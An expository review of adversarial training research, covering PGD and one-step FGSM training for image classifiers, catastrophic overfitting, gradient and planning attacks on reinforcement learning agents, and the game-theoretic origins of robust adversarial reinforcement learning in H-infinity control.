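Here α is the size of one step and Π is the projection, which moves the picture back to the nearest allowed one. For a max-norm budget, this means clipping each pixel separately. If a pixel has brightness 100 and the budget is 8 levels, values from 92 to 108 are allowed. The attack starts at a random allowed value, say 105. If the gradient stays positive, a step of 2 takes the pixel to 107, and a second step would take it to 109, which the projection clips to 108. Because the attack recomputes the gradient after every step, a kink at the original picture affects it much less than it affects FGSM.

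Kurakin's group had already used almost the same attack without the random start, and Biggio's group had published a similar one in 2013. Mądry and colleagues argued that the attack is strong enough to train against, and they trained networks that confirmed this.

Finding the worst change to a picture is very hard in principle, because the loss has many separate peaks. To compare the peaks, the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. If that holds generally, it hardly matters which peak the adversary finds.

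From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, will find much worse changes than PGD does. A network that is robust to PGD should then be robust to all first-order attacks. They did not prove this, and the experiment does not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss. The conjecture also covers only attackers that rely on gradients. But the argument gave trainers a reason to stop adding new attacks to their training one at a time.

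Their MNIST adversary took 40 steps of 0.01 with an ε of 0.3. For CIFAR-10 it took 7 steps of 2 brightness levels with an ε of 8/255. The accuracies of the trained networks were:

| Attack on the trained network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

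The strongest attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean pictures, which was 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without any adversarial training.

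Network size mattered when Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD. Some small networks gave the same answer for every picture, although they could learn the task from clean pictures. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no robustness to PGD. FGSM was a reasonable adversary when ε was small, because the loss is then close to linear across the allowed region.

Mądry and colleagues also warned against testing a network with FGSM alone. In 2015 Shaham's group had reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. An adversary allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into one uniform grey, so no classifier could get 70% right.

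*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training at ImageNet scale, which took 53 machines, 3 of them as backups. The method also added a loss term that pulls together the outputs for a clean picture and its adversarial version, but stronger attacks later defeated this addition. PGD training itself held up, and in *Fast is Better than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter still described it as robust in practice after a series of other defences had failed.

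### A random start and catastrophic overfitting

PGD's drawback was that its repeated steps require a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 training of Mądry's group took more than 80 hours on a single graphics card.

Wong and colleagues went back to the single step and changed its starting point. Their adversary first moves each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, then takes one FGSM step and clips the result to the budget. With this adversary they trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy against PGD at 8/255 in 6 minutes. An ImageNet network reached 43% at the smaller budget of 2/255 in 12 hours on four graphics cards. For CIFAR-10 they compared several versions with an ε of 8/255, using a test attack of 50 steps and 10 restarts:

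| Training adversary | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| The same, with a step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| The same, with a step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

In both failures, the training examples almost never included pixel changes of intermediate size. FGSM from the original picture moves nearly every pixel by the full ε. A step of 16/255 is twice ε, so it carries every pixel to the edge of the allowed range wherever it started. The lack of intermediate changes may also explain why the random step of Tramèr and colleagues worked as an attack but not as a training method. Two moves of ±ε/2 change a pixel by −ε, 0 or ε. An MNIST network that they trained this way resisted more than 90% of such examples,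 but its accuracy under PGD was 18.0%.

Wong and colleagues were generous in calling their method as effective as PGD training. It matched the published accuracy of Mądry's group, but their own PGD run, with the same network and the same modern training techniques, was more than four points better. Most of the speed-up came from changes other than the single step. A learning rate that rises and then falls, low-precision arithmetic and a different network together cut the time PGD training took to reach the 45% mark from 83 hours to 17 minutes, a factor of about 280. Replacing PGD with the single step then made training another 2.8 times faster.

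Wong and colleagues also gave the failure behind the zeros in the table a name, catastrophic overfitting. The network's accuracy against PGD rises for many passes over the data, then quickly drops to zero, while the network continues to resist the one-step attack. They suggest that many earlier attempts at FGSM training failed for this reason. When they started the attack from the original picture and stopped training just before the collapse, the network kept an accuracy of 38.9% under PGD, which a test of only the finished network would have missed.

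In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, and its accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan repeated the run, saving the weights more often, and found that the drop took about 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% between two checkpoints on either side of the drop.

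Over the same interval, the cosine between the direction of the training attack and that of a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The training attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean pictures. Pan had observed a network reaching the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues had described. Even a weak multi-step attack did not reveal the failure, because the network's accuracy against three steps of 2/255 appeared to rise to 86%.

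Pan also asked why training does not correct the mistake. Training programs often keep a slowly changing running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, while 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss is almost flat there, training does not push the weights back.

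*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives another account of the collapse, likening it to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that a network has learned to react to. In this account, the trigger is the pattern that the one-step attack adds, which makes the collapse related to label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several categories share. This finding describes the effect of the collapse more than its cause, and all three accounts could be true at once.

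### Replacing the formula with a trained network

In all of this work the adversary is a formula. Some researchers tried to train a network to take its place. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, built a generator that takes a picture and returns an adversarial version in a single forward pass. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained the generator's weights, θ, to minimise

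$$\sum_i \beta\, L_X\big(g_\theta(x_i), x_i\big) + L_Y\big(f(g_\theta(x_i)), f(x_i)\big).$$

The first term penalises visible changes. The second is low when the classifier f ranks the wrong category the attacker chose highest and keeps the others in their original order. The constant β sets the balance between the two.

For MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained ten generators, one for each digit the classifier was to be tricked into giving. Depending on the design and on β, these succeeded on 62% to 96% of digits on average, and the higher rates came with more visible changes. Generators that fooled the classifier they were trained against 82.5% of the time fooled four others only 8% to 29% of the time.

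Related proposals put such a network inside the training loop. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) lists several, including Lee and colleagues' Generative Adversarial Trainer, and describes their aim as more varied examples, since attacks with many gradient steps tend to produce examples that are too similar. One attacker network on its list can take both the picture and its gradient as input. Such a network is close to a learned optimiser, which uses a trained rule instead of a fixed one to turn a gradient into a step.

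None of this displaced PGD, probably because a trainer who owns the classifier can compute its exact gradient. Baluja and Fischer trained their generator with that same gradient, which they passed back through the frozen classifier. The generator learned an approximate solution to a problem that PGD solves afresh for each picture. It could still have been worthwhile if its attacks were faster, stronger or more varied than PGD's.

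A trained generator produces adversarial examples quickly, but during adversarial training it has to keep learning as the classifier changes. Each of its updates takes a backward pass through the classifier, just as an FGSM example does. Wong and colleagues estimate that one-step training takes about twice the computation of ordinary training, so even an adversary that required no computation could only cut the total by about half.

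There is also little room for a stronger attack. Athalye and colleagues found that taking many steps matters far more than the choice of optimiser. The standard test today is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a much simpler gradient attack with 30 steps gives almost the same results on leading robust models, although AutoAttack takes far more steps and restarts five times. Pan found that AutoAttack's gradient-free component fooled the robust networks on no picture that the gradient attacks had missed, which is evidence against the possibility that gradient attacks agree because they all miss the same weakness.

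Tramèr and colleagues tested whether variety helped by adding examples from more networks. The gain was marginal, and they attributed most of the benefit to the network in training being unable to weaken the attack. A generator that trains alongside the classifier loses this advantage. They warned that such a generator would need careful tuning, because either network might overpower the other and leave training in a similar degenerate state.

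This case against trained generators is indirect, because it rests mostly on comparisons among gradient attacks rather than on a test of PGD against a generator with equal computation. It also applies only where the gradient is available. In a footnote, Baluja and Fischer suggest how to train their generator against a classifier whose internals are hidden. They would send the classifier the altered pictures, turn its answers into a reward, and estimate the generator's gradient from that reward, using the policy gradient method of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did find a minor use in training image classifiers. *SORA* (2026), a paper on one-step methods, mentions a 2021 proposal that used it to set the size of the attack's steps, while the gradient still set their direction.

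### Robust image classification in 2025 and 2026

One-step methods now largely match the accuracy of PGD training, but their reliability remains a problem. Pan compares them on small CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 8/255, measuring accuracy under AutoAttack. The random-start method of Wong and colleagues averages 43.1% and plain PGD training 44.3%, but the standard deviation between runs is 5.3 points for the random-start method and 0.1 for PGD. The best published one-step methods reach about 50%, and PGD training with averaged weights reaches 50.5%.

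Pan's method reaches 50.45% in roughly half the time that PGD training takes. Without protection, two of its four runs collapsed. To prevent this, Pan tests the network against 10-step PGD after every pass over the data and replaces the weights with their running average if accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value. None of the four protected runs ended in collapse, but Pan notes that four successes are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The remedy also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights. It still requires the multi-step attack that one-step training was meant to avoid, because only a multi-step attack can reveal the collapse.

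The highest scores come from much larger networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, because a defence might otherwise adapt to the standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust, counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. In early 2021 the second- and third-ranked models scored 65.9% and 64.6%, about twenty points above the 2017 result of Mądry's group. One of these models had trained on synthetic pictures as well as real ones.

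*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 and one by Wang and colleagues first on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories. The first is a WideResNet-94-16, which has 94 layers, each 16 times the standard width, and the second is a WideResNet-70-16. Even testing such networks takes considerable computation, so the comparison used only a quarter of the test pictures for its attacks.

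Growth of this kind seems to have a limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises a study that trained WideResNets of different sizes on large synthetic data sets. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with network and data set size, and better synthetic pictures made training more efficient, but accuracy levelled off near 90%. Part of the remaining gap arises because some of the attacked pictures also fool people, so the original label is no longer clearly correct.

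A high score is also weak evidence of robustness to changes outside the budget. Athalye and colleagues had already noted that training on max-norm examples gives only limited protection against attacks that use a different distance measure. The same 2025 paper cites earlier findings that rotating or shifting a picture can fool leading models, and that changing its hue and saturation while preserving its brightness can push a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%. A person would still recognise the object in such a picture, though nearly every pixel may have changed by far more than 8/255.

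## Gradient attacks carried over to reinforcement learning, and what they missed (2017–2018)

An agent that plays Atari games usually has a network much like an image classifier's. It takes in the pixels of the last few frames and outputs a number for each action instead of each category. Researchers who began attacking such agents in 2017 could therefore use FGSM almost unchanged. The attack worked immediately, but training against it helped the agents much less than training against gradient attacks had helped image classifiers.

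### FGSM without labels

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents that had already been trained. (Sandy Huang, who led this work, is not the Huang of "Learning with a Strong Adversary".) Their adversary could alter each frame slightly before the agent received it but could not change the game itself.

FGSM's formula needs a correct label, and nobody has labelled the frames of a game with the right move. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained agent plays well, and used its own preferred action, a*, as the label. The loss is then

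$$L = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x),$$

and a step that raises it makes the preferred action less probable. Kurakin's group had done much the same with image classifiers when they built adversarial examples without the true label.

A DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value and has no action probabilities. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes which action that is, so the gradient of the choice is zero for nearly every frame. The researchers therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which divides each e^Q by the sum of them all. Q-values of 2 and 1, for example, become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which vary smoothly with the pixels. They used the softmax only to compute the attack, and the agent still took the action with the highest Q-value.

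"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" (2017) tested agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). The agents were trained with DQN, with A3C, which trains a policy and a critic on many copies of the game at once, or with TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. For each combination of game and algorithm, the paper trained five agents from different random starting weights, kept at most three of the best, and averaged each result over ten games.

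An ε of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, often cut an agent's score by half or more. That ε is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so an ordinary image file could not store the change. The attack therefore assumes someone who can edit the numbers just before they enter the network. An attacker who could only alter the picture on a screen would need a larger ε.

The most damaging version of the attack used a different norm, which limited the total change to the input instead of the change to each pixel. The attack concentrated that change on the few pixels that mattered most. The agents' input had 28,224 numbers (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels), so at an ε of 0.001 the attacker could change about 28 of them from black to white. In one frame of Pong, a simulated game of table tennis, this attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed.

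DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially to the standard max-norm attack. Attackers did not need the target agent's weights, because perturbations computed with a different agent for the same game also lowered its score. These perturbations did less harm, and less still if the two agents had been trained with different algorithms. Huang and colleagues suggested adversarial training as a defence but left it to future work.

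### Choosing the moment

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, independently attacked an A3C agent that played Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, while noise of at least 0.05 severely damaged its play. FGSM perturbations caused severe damage at far smaller sizes.

They also tested how often an attacker has to act, a question that does not arise when each image is classified separately. Perturbing only every tenth frame, with an ε of 0.001, did little harm. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it for the frames in between did as much harm as computing one for every frame, with a tenth of the gradient computations.

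Their third method used the agent's own critic to time its perturbations. The attacker perturbed a frame only when the critic's estimate for the unaltered frame exceeded 1.4, which meant the agent was close to winning a point. This took about 120 injections per episode, compared with 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, and was much more effective. Both attacks used the same perturbation method, so the difference came from the timing.

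In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) explained that timing matters when attacking an agent because the attack succeeds to the extent that it reduces the agent's reward, whereas any wrong answer is enough against a classifier. For example, a wrong move in Pong doesn't reduce the reward while the ball is far away.

Their attacker measured how strongly the agent preferred its best action to its worst, and acted only when this gap was large. It used a slower optimisation attack to push the agent towards the worst action. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

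Lin and colleagues also built an attack that plans ahead to lead the agent to a chosen state of the game. They describe it as the first attack of this kind on such an agent. They trained a second network to predict future frames from a sequence of actions, sampled 2,000 sequences, and kept the 400 whose predicted endings came closest to the target. They resampled around these, perturbed the current frame so that the agent would take the first action of the best sequence, and then planned again from the state the agent reached.

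For targets up to about 40 steps away, this worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The experiment showed that an attacker could steer an agent, but its targets were states that random sequences of actions had reached. It did not search for the targets that would harm the agent most.

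### Training on attacked frames

Kos and Song were also the first to retrain an agent on such attacks, although they called their results preliminary. They continued training their Pong agent while adding random noise or FGSM perturbations to every frame, then froze its weights and attacked it again with FGSM. The agent became resistant when the noise or perturbations used in retraining were large enough, and it also resisted FGSM perturbations larger and smaller than those it had trained on.

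They did not test a stronger attack, and warned that one might still succeed. One of their plots gives the warning some support. It maps the agent's chosen action across a two-dimensional slice of the possible images around one frame. Before retraining, small steps across the slice already changed the action. After retraining, the map looked even more fragmented, whereas a robust agent should choose the same action over a large area around the frame. A single frame is weak evidence, but a network whose gradients had only become less useful to FGSM could produce the same results.

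In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) ran a larger test with DQN agents on Breakout and Pong. Once an agent was near its peak performance, they began attacking a share of its frames with FGSM, using an ε of 0.004, about one brightness level. The score fell and then recovered when they attacked 20% or 40% of the frames, but at 80% or 100% it did not recover before the experiment ended.

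A DQN learns from random samples of its stored past experience. Behzadan and Munir suggested that recovery begins once this store contains enough attacked frames for the samples to represent them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agents never recovered at the higher attack rates, which fill the store with attacked frames fastest.

The agents that did recover played almost as well as before without an attack, and better than before when FGSM altered every frame, though still poorly. A game of Pong goes to 21 points, so the score runs from −21 for losing every point to +21 for winning every point. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that this training raised the score under attack from −21 to only −5.

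Even that gain depended on the attack being weak. Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN on Pong in the same way, with half of its frames under attack, and tested it against PGD with ten steps and a budget of 1/255. It scored −21. Without an attack it scored 10.1, while a normally trained agent scored 21. Image classifiers trained on FGSM had also failed against stronger attacks, but they had not usually lost this much performance when no attack was present.

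One reason for the loss is that a DQN has no fixed label to copy from the clean frame to the altered one. Its training target for an action is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, as estimated by a slightly older copy of the network. If the adversary has altered the next frame, that estimate may be wrong, and the agent learns from the error. The attacks also change the agent's moves, and so which parts of the game it sees. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) notes that adversarial training applied directly to a DQN can stop it from learning the game at all.

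Their solution was to split the agent in two. A Q-network learns in the ordinary way from unaltered frames. A second network, the student, learns to choose the Q-network's preferred action even when an adversary has altered the frame, and it is the student that plays. This gives the trainer a stable label again, and turns the robust half of the problem back into image classification. They trained the student on one-step attacks with an ε of 0.004 and tested it with four-step PGD at the same ε, averaging over 15 games:

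| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN under attack | Student under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Bank Heist | 222.0 | 3.3 | 121.3 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 15.9 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 70.3 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 9,293 |

Gradient-based adversarial training can protect an Atari agent against small changes to its frames, as long as someone first supplies a label. The protection has gaps, as it does for classifiers. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) found that Atari agents made robust by a later method had lost sensitivity to some features of the image and gained sensitivity to others. The smallest changes that fooled these agents were also smoother, with more of their energy in broad patterns than in fine detail.

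### Physical control and the critic's gradient

Simulated robots receive a short list of joint angles and velocities instead of an image. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues used gradient attacks while training agents on four tasks with such inputs: balancing a pole, and making a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a simplified cheetah move forward as fast as possible.

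Later papers, including that of Zhang and colleagues, describe this attack as FGSM, but it leaves out the sign function. FGSM moves every input by the same amount, which makes sense for pixels because they all measure brightness. An angle and a velocity have different units and ranges, so Mandlekar and colleagues scaled the full gradient instead:

$$\delta = \epsilon\, \nabla_s \lVert \mu_\theta(s) \rVert^2,$$

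where μ is the average action that the policy would take in state s. The attack pushes the agent towards larger forces, because these can make a body unstable. It uses no information about reward, and a large force is sometimes the right one.

Besides perturbing observations, they moved the simulated body itself by δ in one set of experiments, and in another they changed physical parameters such as mass and friction to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values. Training failed to converge if the attacks were frequent from the start, so they raised the frequency gradually, up to 10% of the steps for attacks on the state and 50% for attacks on the parameters.

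On the pole task, agents trained on attacked states were far more robust to random disturbances than agents trained with random disturbances. Against adversarial disturbances, they did better at the frequencies used in training but worse at higher ones. Both kinds of training made agents much more robust to changes in mass and friction, but the researchers could not tell whether adversarial training added anything substantial. They trained 15 agents of each type and reported only the one with the best learning curve, because many of the others performed badly. The results therefore show what the method can achieve with luck, but are weak evidence of what a single training run would produce.

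Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected that earlier attacks did not aim at the most harmful action. Huang's loss makes the best action less likely, but may only shift that probability to the second-best action. Pattanaik and colleagues defined the worst action as the one to which the agent's critic assigns the lowest Q-value, and used a loss that falls as that action becomes more likely.

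Their attack on a DQN-type agent computes the gradient of this loss, keeps only its direction, and tries several random step lengths along it. For each resulting false observation, it checks which action the agent would take and looks up that action's Q-value in the *true* state. It keeps the false observation that leads to the lowest value. On two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley, this attack did more damage than Huang's.

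Even random noise did more damage than Huang's attack when the critic was used to pick the worst of several samples. Random noise is nearly harmless to an image classifier, but these tasks have only four and two input numbers, so a few samples cover many of the possible perturbations. A version that followed the gradient for several steps did less damage than the random samples, perhaps because it didn't use the critic to check whether its final point led to a bad action.

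For agents whose actions are continuous forces, the attacker can differentiate the critic's estimate through the policy. Zhang and colleagues later found that the original formula mistakenly evaluated the critic at the false observation. This favours observations that look like bad situations, rather than ones that provoke a bad action in the real situation. The corrected attack, with several gradient steps, was more successful. They also pointed out that the attack depends on the quality of the critic, and that algorithms such as PPO learn only the value of a state, from which an attacker cannot tell which action to provoke.

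Pattanaik and colleagues then continued training their agents under attack. These agents scored higher than ordinary agents with the same total amount of training over a wide range of masses, pole lengths and other physical parameters. This tested robustness to physical changes, and they did not report how well the retrained agents withstood the attack. Zhang and colleagues later tested this and found that the training did not reliably protect agents against strong attacks.

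### An example with four actions

A critic lets the attacker look beyond the current step, but an ordinary critic still leaves something out. Suppose an agent is in a state with four possible actions, and the adversary can make it take any of them by falsifying one observation. For simplicity, there is no discounting, and further attacks make no difference in states B and C:

| Action | Reward now | Next state | Total if the adversary then stops | Total if it attacks again |
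|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | B, worth 10 | 11 | 11 |
| x | 0 | B, worth 10 | 10 | 10 |
| y | 1 | C, worth 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z | 1 | D, worth 8 or −20 | 9 | −19 |

In state D, an agent that observes its state correctly stays safe and collects 8, but an agent that receives one more false observation fails catastrophically.

An adversary that considers only the next reward forces x, the only action with no immediate reward, and reduces the agent's return by 1. An adversary that relies on the ordinary critic forces y, which has the lowest Q-value, and reduces the return by 10. The critic assigns z a value of 9, nearly as high as the best action's, because it was trained on episodes without attacks. An adversary that accounts for its own later attacks forces z and reduces the return by 30.

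Untargeted FGSM does not choose among these outcomes at all. It pushes the agent away from the best action and towards whichever wrong action is easiest to reach. With the softmax that Huang and colleagues used for a DQN, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{a \neq a^*} p_a \left( \nabla_x Q_a - \nabla_x Q_{a^*} \right),$$

where p_a is the softmax probability of action a. Each wrong action thus pulls with a weight equal to its current probability. In the example, these weights are 0.245 for x, 0.090 for z and 0.00003 for y. The sensitivity of each Q-value to the pixels matters as well, but the weights favour the mistakes that the critic considers least serious. FGSM still ruined Atari scores, probably because it attacked every frame, and a player who is slightly wrong all the time soon misses the ball.

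More gradient steps on the current frame would not lead the attacker to z. They would help it force an action that it had already chosen, and the difficulty here is in the choice. To choose correctly, the adversary needs to estimate

$$r + \gamma V_{\nu}(s'),$$

where V_ν(s′) is the agent's expected return from the next state while the adversary, ν, keeps attacking. The ordinary critic estimates the return without attacks. An adversary can learn the other number by playing many episodes in which it does attack, which is a reinforcement learning problem of its own.

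*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an adversary that defeats an agent with no neural network. The agent must cross a grid to reach a target while avoiding traps. Its policy is a table listing the best move for every square, so there are no network gradients to exploit. The adversary can make the agent believe it is on a neighbouring square. It plans over many steps to send the agent into a trap again and again, and the agent never reaches the target. Smoothing a network's response to its pixels would not remove this weakness, which lies in the route the agent chose.

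### Threats that no input gradient describes

In principle, an attacker could plan ahead with gradients alone by differentiating the agent's total reward with respect to the first false observation, through every action and state that follows. This requires the derivative of the environment, which is not available for a closed game program or a real robot. The attacks of 2017 computed gradients only through the agent's networks.

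Lin and colleagues considered an attacker who may act only a limited number of times and must choose which steps to attack, and the perturbation for each, to make the total reward as low as possible. An episode of L steps offers 2^L ways to choose when to attack, or about 10^30 for 100 steps, and every choice changes the observations that follow, so they used their rule about the agent's preferences instead. Their planning attack used a learned model in place of the game, so its success was limited by the accuracy of the model's predictions. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning needs no such model. It doesn't need the agent's weights either, because it can treat the agent as part of its environment.

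Many of the problems an agent can face also come from outside its input. A patch of ice can move a car while every sensor reading is correct. In their two papers, Zhang and colleagues list other such threats that researchers have studied, including changed masses and friction, interference with the agent's actions, corrupted rewards during training, and opponents who act in the same environment.

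Mandlekar and colleagues applied gradients to mass and friction by adding them to the list of numbers that describes the state, so that they could differentiate with respect to them. They acknowledged that this information is not usually available in the real world. The method also does not help with an opponent. In the same year, another group trained a second agent to apply forces directly to the simulated robot, an approach called robust adversarial reinforcement learning.

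## Robust adversarial reinforcement learning and its roots in control theory (1994–2019)

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, posted in March 2017, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained a simulated robot together with a second agent that applies forces to it. They took this adversary from control theory, where engineers had designed controllers against imaginary opponents for decades, and they mention adversarial training of classifiers only in their survey of related research. The paper appeared a month after Huang and colleagues posted the first FGSM attacks on trained agents and two months before Kos and Song posted their retraining experiment. Kos and Song may have done their work earlier than that, since they sent their paper to the same workshop as Huang's group. The learned adversary was not a response to the weak results of gradient-based training for agents, because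 other researchers documented those results only later.

### Modelling error as a hostile force

An engineer designs a controller for a model of a machine, and the model is always somewhat wrong. Take a pendulum that a motor at the pivot has to hold upright. Let θ be its angle from the vertical and u the motor's torque. If the model has a 1 kg weight on a 1 m rod, with slight friction, it predicts

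$$\ddot\theta = 9.8 \sin\theta - 0.01\,\dot\theta + u,$$

where each dot stands for a rate of change. Suppose the real weight is 3 kg and the friction is thirty times as high. The heavier pendulum responds only a third as much to the motor, and its true equation is

$$\ddot\theta = 9.8 \sin\theta - 0.1\,\dot\theta + \tfrac{1}{3}u.$$

The real pendulum moves exactly as the model would if an imaginary opponent applied an extra torque, w = −⅔u − 0.09θ̇. The first term cancels two thirds of the motor's torque. Random noise could not imitate this, because it would not consistently oppose the motor.

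H-infinity control, which Zames proposed in 1981, designs the controller for the worst-case disturbance. It is named after the H-infinity norm, which measures the largest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency. *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator* (Rawlings and Mannini, 2025) traces the underlying problem to Bulgakov in the 1940s and to competing Soviet and Western groups in the 1960s. Başar and Bernhard's 1991 book, *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*, treats H-infinity control as a zero-sum game between the controller and the disturbance.

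With z for the error that the engineer wants to keep small, the game is

$$\min_u \max_w \int_0^\infty \big( z^2 - \kappa^2 w^2 \big)\, dt.$$

The constant κ is the largest amplification the engineer will accept. If the controller keeps this integral at or below zero for every w when the machine starts from rest, the total squared error never exceeds κ² times the total squared disturbance. The small-gain theorem then guarantees stability for any modelling error that feeds back a disturbance smaller than 1/κ times the error, so the engineer only needs to know how large the modelling error can be.

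Controllers designed for the worst case usually perform worse than standard ones under ordinary conditions. Rawlings and Mannini simulated a car's suspension under bumps, ramps and other road disturbances, and a worst-case controller of this kind beat a standard one in only 30% of cases. The figure was also 30% in similar tests on a chemical reactor.

### Games between learning agents

H-infinity theory assumes that the engineer can write down the machine's equations. An agent that learns by trial and error needs a definition of the game that works without those equations. In 1994, Littman supplied one in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

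A two-player zero-sum Markov game is an MDP with a second set of actions. In state s the agent chooses a and the opponent chooses o. The next state and the reward depend on both, and the opponent tries to make the agent's total reward as low as possible. The value of a state is what the agent can guarantee against the best reply:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s, a, o).$$

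Game theorists had studied Markov games since 1953, four years before MDPs appeared, under the name "stochastic games". Littman learned this only after publication. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), he remarked that an MDP is a Markov game whose minimising player has only one choice in every state.

Littman tested the idea with a game of football on a grid of four by five squares. One method, minimax-Q, learned the values in the formula above. The other was ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's choices. Each method trained one player against an opponent that moved at random and another against a copy of the same learner. Littman then froze each of the four players and trained a new challenger to beat it:

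| Player | Won against a random opponent | Won against a hand-written opponent | Won against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random moves | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random moves | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

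The last player looked the strongest until it faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Q-learning settles on one fixed move for each position, and in this game a defender who knows the attacker's move can always block it. Minimax-Q won some games against its challengers, but fewer than the half that a perfect minimax player would have won, so it had not finished learning after a million steps.

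Minimax-Q solves a small optimisation problem (a linear program) at every step of learning and stores a separate value for each combination of state and actions. This is feasible for a grid with a handful of moves, but not for a robot whose joints can apply any force within a range.

### A controller and a disturber that learn together

Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, combined H-infinity control with learning. (Later papers usually cite the journal version of 2005.) They added a term to the agent's reward r for withstanding a disturbance:

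$$q = r + \kappa^2 w^2.$$

The controller, or actor, tries to maximise the total of q, and a second learner, the disturber, tries to minimise it. A disturbance can be any size, but it also adds to q, so it helps the disturber only if it lowers the rest of q by more than it adds. The constant κ thus penalises disturbances without limiting their size, much as the constant c did in the L-BFGS attack on image classifiers.

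The actor and the disturber share one critic, and both learn without using the equations of the machine. Each adds small random variations to its actions. When the result is better than the critic predicted, the actor shifts towards the variation it has just tried, and the disturber shifts away from its own.

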